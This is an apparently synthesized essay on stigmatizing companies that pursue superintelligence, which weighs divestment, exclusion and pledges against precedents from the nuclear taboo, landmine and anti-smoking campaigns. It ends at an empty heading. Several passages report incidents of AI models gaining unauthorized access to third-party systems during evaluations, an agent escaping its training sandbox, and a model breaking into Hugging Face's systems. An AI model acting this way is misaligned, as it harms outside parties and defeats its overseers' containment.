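# Stigmatizing companies that pursue superintelligence: divestment, exclusion and reputational pressure

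## Why stigma might be aimed at companies

Stigmatizing a company means making it seem disgraceful, so that other people become unwilling to deal with it even where the law allows it. Campaigners have tried this on the makers of cigarettes, landmines and nuclear weapons, and some critics of artificial intelligence would like to try it on the companies that pursue superintelligence. A pension fund might sell its shares in such a company, an insurer might refuse to cover it, an engineer might turn down a job there, or a town might reject its data centre.

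The word "superintelligence" is used loosely, but campaigners mostly take their definition from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, where it means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the statement in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

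The early signatories listed in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) are an odd mixture, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a poll run by the institute, 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That claim goes beyond the poll result, since a person can dislike unregulated development and still want American companies to build superintelligence first.

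### The nuclear taboo

Nuclear weapons already carry this kind of stigma. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. In her account, the taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, which is distinct from the record of non-use, since that could also come from luck or fear. She calls it a "bright line" norm, meaning that a single violation would put everyone in a new and frightening world.

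Few people in the 1950s expected a stigma against using nuclear weapons. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, thought that tactical nuclear weapons would inevitably gain "conventional" status, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs predicted in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept their use.

The obvious rival explanation for why nuclear weapons were not used is deterrence, the fear that the other side will strike back. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* answers with cases in which the other side could not have struck back. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead for about a decade after 1945. It later fought in Vietnam, and in 1991 against Iraq, without using the weapons. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Tannenwald claims only that no explanation works without the taboo, not that the taboo explains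 most of the non-use. Realists, who explain international relations by power and interest, reply that a taboo that always agrees with prudence is hard to tell apart from prudence. The political scientist John Mueller goes further and argues that rich countries were turning away from major war anyway, even without nuclear weapons. It is hard to establish why something did not happen, and the dispute remains unsettled.

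The taboo also differs from law. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons. The World Court had concluded in 1996 that their use would "generally" be unlawful, but it left open the case of a state fighting for its survival. A 2017 treaty does ban the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The taboo does not forbid states to own nuclear weapons or prepare to use them. The world's arsenals grew to nearly 70,000 weapons by the 1980s, while the belief that nobody may use one was getting stronger.

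The nuclear taboo restrains governments, meaning presidents, ministers and generals. Activists, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons built it up against steady opposition from Washington. A contractor that assembles warheads does not break it. This makes it an awkward model for superintelligence in one important respect, because the Statement's signatories want to stop development and the taboo did not cover the development of nuclear weapons.

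### Who is building it

Companies are the ones trying to build superintelligence, and several have announced it as their aim. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg moved Meta's AI work into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, telling staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team in November. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself and had capped the size of the models it could train. Nolan names Google DeepMind, along with Meta and OpenAI, as actively pursuing superintelligence.

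OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they also asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said they would rather never build it than lose human control.

In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

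Zuckerberg wants "personal" superintelligence, and Microsoft wants "humanist" superintelligence, which Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, defines as advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity. By that definition, Microsoft already meets half of the Statement's demand. Critics will say that nobody yet knows how to build such a system, and that a prohibition until scientists agree would cover humanist superintelligence too. But the stigma still has to work against companies that claim to share the concern behind it.

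### How disgrace reaches a company

*A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, by Devers, Dewett and colleagues, defines stigma as a label that leads some group to see a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw" in an organization and to see the organization as an example of a bad type. A bad reputation, by contrast, is based on one company's own record. Stigma comes with disgust or fear, and the group uses it to enforce its own values, often by withholding business. Devers and her colleagues also argue that people blame an organization more harshly when they think it chose the thing that disgraces it, and companies pursuing superintelligence chose to do so.

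Stigma does economic harm mostly through association. Hampel and Tracey's *How Organizations Move From Stigma to Legitimacy* describes investors, customers and prospective employees staying away because they fear being stigmatized too, until the organization lacks the resources it needs to survive. This could happen to a company that trains frontier models in five places.

One reason to target companies is that they need capital. If enough investors refuse to hold a company's shares and bonds, the remaining ones can ask for a higher return, which makes raising money more expensive. A refusal by a very large holder, such as Norway's state-owned fund, might also make smaller investors uneasy about staying in. Anthropic does not look vulnerable to this today, since Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to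 buy computing power, and expects the company to need more.

Credit and insurance work through contracts, so losing either can hurt a company suddenly. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that some of its computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and make debt due sooner. For a company in that position, one lender's refusal to renew can cost far more than the loan itself. Insurers matter partly because lenders commonly require borrowers to insure the building that secures a loan, so a data centre without insurance may be unable to get a mortgage.

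Stigma can also make it harder for a company to hire and keep staff. Few people can train a frontier model, and most of them could work elsewhere, so a company whose engineers are embarrassed to work there has to pay them more or persuade them that the embarrassment is undeserved. Microsoft is trying to persuade them. Suleyman's statement of his team's mission promises to keep humans in control and ends by inviting readers to get in touch about joining.

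Customers can leave faster than anyone else. According to Mills, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers can cut their usage relatively quickly, while its own commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A modest loss of sales would therefore leave the company with less revenue to cover large fixed costs. Stigma might not cause that loss, though, because a business that depends on a model for its daily work has good reasons to keep quiet and keep paying.

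The last channel for stigma is official permission. A company needs planning consent, electricity, water and the goodwill of regulators, and officials dislike being seen to help a stigmatized one. The evidence comes from *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole* (Hudson and Okhuysen, 2009), a study of men's bathhouses that treats regulators, along with customers and suppliers, as partners to whom the stigma could pass. The bathhouses survived by avoiding attention, shielding their partners from it, and adjusting their methods to the hostility around them. A company with a gigawatt data centre would find this harder, but it also has many more allies.

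How long stigma lasts depends on what it is attached to. Hudson (2008), in *Against all odds*, distinguishes event stigma from core stigma. An organization can recover from event stigma, which follows a single episode, but not from core stigma, which attaches to what the organization fundamentally does. Hampel and Tracey give bankruptcy as an example of event stigma and arms production as an example of core stigma.

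AI companies have had incidents that a stigma campaign could use. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Altman and Brockman have since cited the pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost", in arguing for shared rules. An episode that might have disgraced the company thus became evidence of its good faith. Campaigns built on scandals are weak in this respect because audiences tend to forgive an organization that admits a mistake and corrects it, and the company can then go back to building superintelligence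 with its standing restored.

A stigma on the pursuit of superintelligence itself would be harder to remove by apologizing, but it would affect companies unevenly. Frontier AI is close to the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have other large businesses that could dilute the stigma, much as arms makers dilute theirs by also operating in uncontroversial markets.

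Hudson's "cannot" may also be too strong. The Victorian elite despised Thomas Cook's travel agency for its core business of taking people of modest means on tours that only the rich had been able to take. Newspapers attacked his "excursion mania" in 1861 but had come round by 1877. Hampel and Tracey found that Cook first showed his critics that he was no threat to them, then that he was useful to society, and that some of them became his advocates. AI companies are well placed to try to show that they are useful to society, and OpenAI's post already mentions treatments for diseases.

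Stigma can affect a company even if not everyone disapproves of it. Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025) stress in *Organizational Stigma* that different audiences judge the same organization differently. A pension fund might consider a company a disgrace while a government ministry considers it a national champion. The effect depends on whether the people who disapprove control something the company needs.

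### Firms are not states

The case for aiming stigma at companies rests on their need for voluntary support. A company must attract and keep investors, recruits and buyers, any of whom can refuse without passing a law or winning an election. A government, by contrast, pays for its arsenal out of taxes and can order people to guard it.

But a company also has ways out that a government lacks. It can close the offending line of business, as campaigners want, and Hampel and Tracey note that intense pressure does sometimes force firms out of stigmatized operations. It can also sell the line, in which case the same people may carry on the same work under an owner who cares less about the stigma. It can move to a country where the work is a source of pride. If it stops, its rivals can hire its engineers and take over its customers. States can change course too, though Sweden and Switzerland did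 not have to worry that a competitor would buy their nuclear weapons programmes. Tannenwald notes that both once assumed they would acquire the weapons and then dropped the idea.

A company is easier to influence than a government, but the pursuit of superintelligence is harder to stop. The worst outcome for a campaigner would be to drive out the companies most sensitive to shame and leave the work to the others.

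Governments may also side with the companies. Altman and Brockman write that countries increasingly see the most capable AI systems as vital to their security, and a government that believes this can step in as lender or customer when others grow nervous. Campaigners can take some encouragement from Tannenwald's history of the nuclear taboo, which developed despite official American resistance. But it developed slowly, and she finds only a tentative taboo by the 1960s, after the bombing of two cities and some fifteen years of agitation.

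Tegmark argues that stigma should lead to legal limits, because competition makes it hard for companies to stop on their own. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reports that Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major US developers but didn't expect them to sign, because each feels "an irresistible pressure to keep going" and not be overtaken. In a March 2023 letter, his institute had asked for a temporary pause on more powerful models. None of the major companies agreed, and the letter's most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. Tegmark said it was therefore necessary to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" "to the point where the U.S. government just ...".

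Under this plan, refusals by investors and engineers do not have to stop any company on their own. They have to make the race embarrassing enough that politicians find it easier to restrict than to defend. A restriction would then bind companies that do not care about their reputation as well as those that do, at least where the United States can enforce it. OpenAI's executives now make a similar argument from the companies' side, asking for shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Constantin points out that they do not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

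The government has begun to step in, though perhaps not in the way Tegmark meant. In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* described the Trump administration as setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers. That system could grow into the law Tegmark wants. It could also protect the companies' reputations, because a developer that has passed a government check could cite it to investors who find its business disgraceful.

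## Choosing the companies and what to ask of them

Anyone acting on Tegmark's plan has to decide which companies to name and what a company would have to do to get its name removed. American campaigners against landmines faced both questions in 1996, and they kept unusually good records of how each company responded.

### The landmine letters

No American company made antipersonnel mines from start to finish. According to Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997), the Pentagon usually gave a contract to one large company, which bought parts from many others, and government-owned ammunition plants often did the final assembly. The campaigners therefore had to trace suppliers. Their best material came from the court file of a legal dispute between the US government and Accudyne, a mine assembler in Wisconsin, that ran from 1993 to 1995. The file contained invoices naming the firms that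 sold Accudyne parts. One covered 6,005 resistor networks from Allen-Bradley, delivered in April 1990 for a mine called the Volcano. The researchers also used a commercial database of federal contracts and Freedom of Information Act requests. They identified 47 companies, compared with the 21 that the Defense Department had acknowledged. The database mostly lumped antipersonnel and antitank mines together, so many of the dollar figures cover both.

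Human Rights Watch wrote to the 47 companies that it would soon publish a list of landmine makers, which a coalition of more than a hundred organizations would use to stigmatize them. It asked the companies to give up the work before then, promised to publish the names of those that did alongside the list, and offered Motorola's recent pledge to stop as a model. When a company denied any involvement, the researchers usually sent it the invoices.

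Seventeen companies renounced future involvement, seventeen refused in writing, and thirteen sent no written reply. The numbers of renunciations and refusals are equal partly because Human Rights Watch counted Alliant Techsystems and two of its subsidiaries as three refusals but Hughes Aircraft and its subsidiaries as a single renunciation. *Fields of Nightmares* (Hogendoorn, 1998) reported that nineteen companies had renounced involvement by the following spring. Human Rights Watch's 2000 follow-up, *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*, adds only one more, Quantic Industries. So most of the companies that gave way did so under the threat of publication, and three more did so during the three years of actual stigma that followed.

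Most companies also gave up little business by making the promise. Stockpiles were full, American production of antipersonnel mines had stopped by the end of 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more before 2004. Several companies complained that it was unfair to list them for work they no longer did, and the campaigners answered that they wanted a guarantee about the future. A few renunciations did affect current business. For example, a plastics firm in Minnesota told Accudyne that it would stop moulding mine parts and send back the tooling.

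Motorola had agreed before the letters went out. In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia shot a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company began an internal investigation and talks with the campaigners. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told it that American mines also contained its parts, and an audit confirmed this. In July it promised to "do everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part "intended for use in an antipersonnel mine", and it sent its plants a forty-page compliance manual. The wording suited a maker of general-purpose chips because it did not require Motorola to know where every chip ended up. Many later renunciations copied it almost word for word.

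Alliant had more business to protect. It and its subsidiary Accudyne had won about $486 million in contracts for mines, including antitank mines, between 1985 and 1995. Most firms on the list only sold parts, but Accudyne assembled a substantial portion of the mines, according to *Meet the people who make land mines*. Alliant was also the only company to lobby hard against an American moratorium on mine exports, which it said could cost US producers $500 million to $650 million in overseas sales. Its chief executive, Richard Schwartz, praised the international campaign for drawing attention to the problem, but called it "irresponsible" to blame companies like his and said the effort would be better spent "stigmatizing the governments that violate international law".

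Alliant argued that its mines were the responsible kind because they destroyed themselves after a set time and American forces used them with discipline. Microsoft could defend its "humanist" superintelligence in a similar way. Alliant refused to sign while it still expected to sell more mines. Hughes Aircraft had taken $58.6 million in mine contracts but signed after leaving the business, so being an arms maker does not explain Alliant's refusal.

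Some companies refused to renounce mines for reasons that had little to do with money. Raytheon had sold the business that once made mine parts, but it declined because it did not generally renounce lines of work. AAI, a defence contractor, said it had no intention of making mines but asked the campaigners not to list it among the companies renouncing them, perhaps because their praise would not have helped its relationship with the Pentagon.

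The most useful case for an investor campaign is Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker in Utah. It first told Human Rights Watch that it might supply mine parts again in "demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. Then Norwegian reporters learned that the company would be on the list. The Norwegian state owned most of Dyno and had banned mine production at home, and the reporters asked whether the state would let an American subsidiary get around the ban. Within days the company promised never to make the components.

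### A boycott and a report card

Campaigners against landmines opposed a weapon that had already maimed people in dozens of countries. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision, have had to base their case mostly on what organizations might build, which makes their position closer to that of superintelligence's opponents.

In February 2018 the Korean university KAIST opened a research centre on defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than fifty AI researchers from thirty countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Shin gave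 the assurance almost at once. The organizer, Toby Walsh, consulted the other signatories, and they called off the boycott within days (Times Higher Education, *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, 2018).

KAIST responded quickly, but it is less clear what the researchers won. The Korea Times (2018) lists the centre's four main tasks as navigation for an unmanned submarine, a command system, aviation training and object tracking. KAIST's promise allowed it to continue all four, provided a human stayed in control. The president may only have been describing what he had always meant to do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, objected that boycotting a whole university over one laboratory was "a bit extreme" (Crowder, 2018).

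In 2019 the Dutch peace organization PAX tried disclosure instead, sending a questionnaire to 50 technology firms in 12 countries. It graded them on whether they had technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, worked on military projects, and had promised not to contribute to such weapons. PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* lists seven firms as showing best practice, 22 as of medium concern and 21 as of high concern. PAX asked firms to make a public commitment, adopt a clear policy and tell employees what they were working on.

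PAX's grades depended heavily on whether a firm was willing to talk. According to Klare (2019), *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, a firm with military work that ignored the questionnaire could be placed in the worst group, as Amazon and Microsoft were. This gave companies a reason to answer, and some made written commitments that outsiders could later hold them to. But PAX was grading policies, which companies can change. Google earned its good grade with a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, made after thousands of its staff protested against a Pentagon contract. It dropped the promise in 2025.

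### Whom to name

Campaigners can threaten a penalty that is broader than their demand. The KAIST signatories threatened to boycott the whole university to get an assurance about one centre, and Human Rights Watch suggested that consumers avoid all the products of companies that refused to make a promise about mines.

The difference between targeting a company and targeting its advanced AI work hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it matters a great deal for Alphabet or Microsoft. One idea from 2022 was a stock index, like the ethical ones pension savers can already choose, that excludes every company trying to build artificial general intelligence. The obvious objection is that most of what a trillion-dollar company does has nothing to do with advanced AI, so a dollar withdrawn from its shares takes perhaps a cent from the project.

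A large shareholder could get around this by, for example, offering to keep its whole stake in Alphabet if the company moved a stated sum from capabilities research at Google DeepMind into safety work. Alphabet could find it cheaper to move the money than to lose the shareholder. The offer works only if its terms are precise and the shareholder stays once the company has met them. The KAIST signatories similarly ended their boycott once the university met their terms.

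A campaign could also target one act, such as training a particular model without outside checks. Outsiders can verify an act more easily than an ambition, but the company can also more easily apologize for it and move on. If the campaign objects to the whole pursuit of superintelligence, the company has more room to argue about definitions. After the movement against mines gained support, the Pentagon began calling the Claymore, long classed as an antipersonnel mine, a "command-detonated munition". Its manufacturer then told Human Rights Watch that it did not make the mines in question. A developer could similarly say that it is building an assistant or a scientist, so campaigners need an exclusion rule that describes systems by what they can do.

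Suppliers were easier to persuade in the landmine campaign because mines were a sideline for them. But AI chips are the main business of Nvidia, their largest maker, and several hyperscalers sell computing power to developers while building frontier models themselves. A promise like Motorola's would require these companies to turn away their best customers. Construction firms, universities and makers of ordinary electrical equipment are more likely to make such a promise, but they would also be easier to replace. Human Rights Watch saw this problem in the landmine campaign and asked competitors not to fill any gap left by the companies that withdrew, but it had no way to enforce the request.

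It seems better to write to all the developers at once than to single one out. There are few enough of them that this takes little effort, and publishing a list of which have agreed and which have not puts pressure on all those that have not. Singling out a company makes sense when it has a particular weakness, as KAIST had in its dependence on foreign colleagues. Otherwise its rivals can stand by and take its customers.

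### What to request

Human Rights Watch asked for a promise about the future, the KAIST signatories asked for a conditional assurance, and PAX asked mainly for a public policy. Nobody in these three cases had to close a profitable line of business. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want development to stop, which is much closer to what the campaigners wanted from Alliant than to what they got from Motorola.

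A conditional pledge is easier to obtain, but it may achieve very little. Altman and Brockman have already said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, so a pledge in those words would change nothing. To be useful, a pledge has to rule out something the company would otherwise do within a year or two and specify who decides whether the condition is met. "We will not train a system above this level until an outside body has approved the safety case" would qualify, whereas "We will proceed responsibly" would not.

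The least demanding request is for disclosure. Campaigners could ask each company how capable its unreleased models are, what would make the company stop development, and whether staff may refuse to work on superintelligence. There is little use in asking whether companies intend to build it, since several have announced that they do. Campaigners can check the answers they receive and give lower grades to companies that don't respond, provided the questions are ones a company could reasonably answer in public.

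### Whether to do it at all

The case for stigma comes mostly from Tegmark, who argues that it can lead to law. In his essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Geoffrey Miller argues for a non-violent movement against AI that would use social, cultural, political and economic pressure. Advocates of this approach add that a ban needs officials willing to enforce it against rich and determined people, and that officials will hesitate if they admire those people.

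The landmine campaign is an imperfect precedent. More than 120 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines in December 1997, eight months after *Exposing the Source* came out, but more than forty governments had called for a ban before Human Rights Watch wrote to the companies. President Clinton had also endorsed the goal, and the letters quoted him. The campaigners could shame American companies partly because governments had already condemned the weapon, and even so the United States did not sign the treaty.

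There is better evidence that stigma gives insiders a reason to act. Norway's government already had a rule and needed only an embarrassing question to apply it to Dyno. Google's employees already disliked the Pentagon contract. In both cases, the people with power over the company agreed with the campaigners before the campaign reached them.

The most serious objection is that stigma could drive out the companies most sensitive to shame. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander the worry that reckless companies would then reach superintelligence first, and that a slowdown would mainly affect the United States. The landmine results fit the first half of this worry, since Motorola left the business and Alliant stayed.

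Campaigners can reply that Motorola's departure made it easier for other companies to follow, and that a campaign targeting every developer at once and seeking a law does not leave development to the worst of them.

This reply is weaker for AI than for mines. Motorola and Alliant did not compete, so Motorola's exit did not help Alliant, whereas an AI developer that stopped would help its rivals. The reply works only if the law is in place before the careful companies have fallen far behind, which nobody can guarantee.

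Foreign developers are an even harder problem. The American campaigners had no leverage over China and Russia, which Hogendoorn thought were probably the largest mine producers and where the state owned most of the factories. Neither country signed the treaty, but both had declared some kind of moratorium on exports. By Hogendoorn's count, the only known exporters that had not were Iran, Iraq, Serbia and Vietnam. So a stigma can spread to governments that reject the law it led to. But those governments gave up a small trade and kept their own mines, while a government that believes superintelligence will decide the next war would have to give up building it.

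Stigma could also harm safety work. AI developers and the people who worry about them have long been part of the same social world, and many safety researchers work at the companies or depend on them for access to models. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) illustrates how odd this is with an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace are two beloved branches and go to the same parties. Critics of stigma fear that campaigners would lose this access and get nothing for it. Researchers who felt hounded out of one company might do the same work at another, with less sympathy for the campaigners.

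Defenders of stigma think that critics' friendliness with the companies is itself harmful. If someone says that a company may kill everyone and then goes to its parties, a sensible listener will conclude that the danger can't be that serious. Owning shares has the same effect. Some people who fear AI deliberately invest in it because they think their few thousand dollars won't move the price and the gains will pay for safety research. The arithmetic is probably right for a small saver, but the argument is worse for a well-known critic, because people will cite the critic's investments against them and the critic may find a pause less attractive as the shares go up.

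People also disagree about when to stigmatize a company. If only a few people think a company is wicked, calling it wicked forces everyone else to side with either the company or the accuser, and they may well side with the company. Vegans who denounce meat-eaters have this problem in most countries. Supporters of stigma answer that opponents of superintelligence are already a majority but don't know it, and they can cite the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll. But agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, so a better test is whether people will give something up. A campaign can find that out with little effort by starting with a request that a pension trustee or an engineer could defend to a sceptical colleague.

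Supporters and critics of AI divestment both compare it to fossil fuel divestment, but the comparison may make AI divestment look easier than it is. Investors could leave oil at a time when solar panels and batteries were becoming cheap enough to replace some of it, so selling suited both their principles and their returns. Sceptics overstate the difference when they say that AI has no such substitute, since a business can often use older software, narrower models or its own staff. But a fund that sells its AI shares during a boom has to explain the missing returns to its members every year. It is therefore worth estimating how much a fund would give up, and how much the companies would be affected, before asking anyone to divest.

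## Wording the charge without raising the companies' prestige

The obvious charge against these companies is that they may build something able to end humanity, but this also implies that their engineers are extraordinarily capable. An investor who hears this charge might conclude that the companies are disgraceful, or that they are about to become the most valuable businesses in the world.

### Criti-hype

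Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims but calls the result terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the idea to writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors, meaning advertising so effective that people can hardly help buying. On this view, a critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is repeating the sales pitch. Vice's technology podcast introduced Vinsel by saying that talk of ruin is "what people tell you when they're selling something".

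According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that academics would rather study the latest hyped technology, which few people use and which has hurt nobody yet, than the things already doing harm. This fits frontier AI less well than it once did, because critics can now point to events as well as forecasts. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

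Some evidence suggests that talk of danger has helped the companies. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that it worked as product differentiation for Anthropic, marking it as the careful company. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, as in some ways the company's main selling point. It quotes the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, where the statement that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" could be read as a warning or a boast.

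The reply is that fear also brings regulation and refusal. Nuclear weapons were impressive too, and a taboo against using them still formed. A warning can make people think a company is more capable and also make them less willing to deal with it. The prestige problem is worst with audiences who are looking for capability, mainly investors and ambitious engineers. It matters less to a town council deciding on a data centre, which gains nothing extra if the models there turn out to be brilliant.

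### What the anti-smoking ads attacked

The best measurements of how different wordings work come from tobacco control. Health officials call their general approach denormalization, which the Norwegian study *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* defines as enforcing the idea that tobacco use "is not a mainstream or normal activity in society". The approach was also meant to delegitimize the tobacco industry.

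In 1998 tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 US states for $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement created a nonprofit, the American Legacy Foundation, which in February 2000 launched a national advertising campaign called "truth" for 12- to 17-year-olds who were open to smoking. The campaign's designers assumed that teenagers smoke to look independent and rebellious, so they presented the cigarette companies as something to rebel against. The ads used the industry's own statements to show how it had marketed cigarettes to young people and obscured the health effects of smoking.

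Philip Morris was running a rival campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", in which teenage role models explained why they had decided not to smoke. The campaign left out addiction and the long-term health effects.

Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's. They surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone before "truth" began and again ten months later, and adjusted statistically for differences between the respondents. Those who had seen "truth" ads held stronger anti-tobacco beliefs. Those who had seen the Philip Morris ads generally did not, and they were more likely to be open to smoking. In a longer report on the same surveys, *Getting to the Truth*, Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) found that 75% of the age group recalled a specific "truth" ad and 66% recalled a Philip Morris one. When Farrelly and his colleagues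 sorted the ads by message, ads about the industry's manipulation and ads about long-term health effects were both received better than ads that taught teenagers to refuse a cigarette.

These surveys can't show what caused what, because a teenager already drawn to smoking may be more likely to notice cigarette-company ads. The foundation also had an interest in the result, and its president, Cheryl Healton, was one of the researchers.

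Three years later, Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) used a stronger design in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between "truth" antismoking ads and youth smoking*. They used a separate national survey of about 50,000 students a year from 1997 to 2002 to test whether smoking fell faster in places that had received more "truth" advertising. Smoking among the students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of that fall to the campaign. That is about 1.6 percentage points, or 16 fewer smokers per thousand students. This comparison accounts for places that always smoked more, but not for places where smoking would have fallen faster anyway.

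Later results are mixed. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed 16,327 students through three surveys. Among those who weren't smoking at the start, students who remembered seeing "truth" often had 25% lower odds of starting than those who rarely saw it. Frequent recall of the Philip Morris ads was associated with 76% higher odds of intending to smoke soon, but not with actually starting. However, the project began as an experiment in which researchers increased "truth" advertising in some communities and not in others, and it found no significant difference between them. With only seven communities, it could easily have missed a real effect. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which used data from 2002 to 2017, found no sign that exposure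 in the last year of school affected whether people had started smoking by 19 or 20. Florida ran its own "truth" campaign from 1998 and had cut its budget from $78 million to $1 million by 2003. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that smoking then rose among those aged 16 and over.

I would draw a narrower lesson from the anti-smoking ads than campaigners usually do. The ads attacked the industry's deceit and the danger of its product together. The foundation judged "Body Bags" its most effective ad, and that ad's message was that the industry's product kills 1,200 people a day. The researchers measured whether teenagers smoked, not whether anyone refused to lend to Philip Morris. Nobody admires a cigarette for being lethal, so calling the product deadly didn't risk flattering the companies. The campaign shows that attacking an industry's honesty can work, but it can't show whether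 calling an AI company dangerous makes it look better.

The Philip Morris campaign is relevant to the companies' own warnings because a company can publicize a risk in a way that doesn't hurt its business and may leave audiences less worried. But Anthropic's warnings are a poor match for "Think. Don't Smoke" because they dwell on the harms its own product could cause, a subject Philip Morris left out.

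Denormalization was not aimed at smokers, but several studies cited in the Norwegian paper suggest that it also helped stigmatize those who remained, including people who had tried to quit and failed. A campaign against AI companies could likewise stigmatize office workers who use a chatbot because their employer bought it, so its sentences should keep the company as their subject.

### The warnings of September 2026

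Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, speaking for himself, agreed that the people building these systems think the technology might wipe out humanity. He said commercial pressure was one of their reasons for continuing.

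Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that help build their successors. Most headlines left this out, according to State of AI.

When Anthropic's head of alignment announced that there is no plan, some people suspected a stunt, since the company was about to sell shares to the public. State of AI replies that no bank arranging a $2 trillion listing wants its client to make such an announcement. That seems right about motive, but a warning can still impress investors even if it wasn't meant to.

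The warnings produced calls for restriction. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty, writing that the debate ran from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" and that governments had to step in either way. Even David Sacks, an investor close to Donald Trump who has long accused Anthropic of exploiting fear for political advantage, said the listing "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included spoof risk factors for the company, one of which called the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

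### What Anthropic told investors

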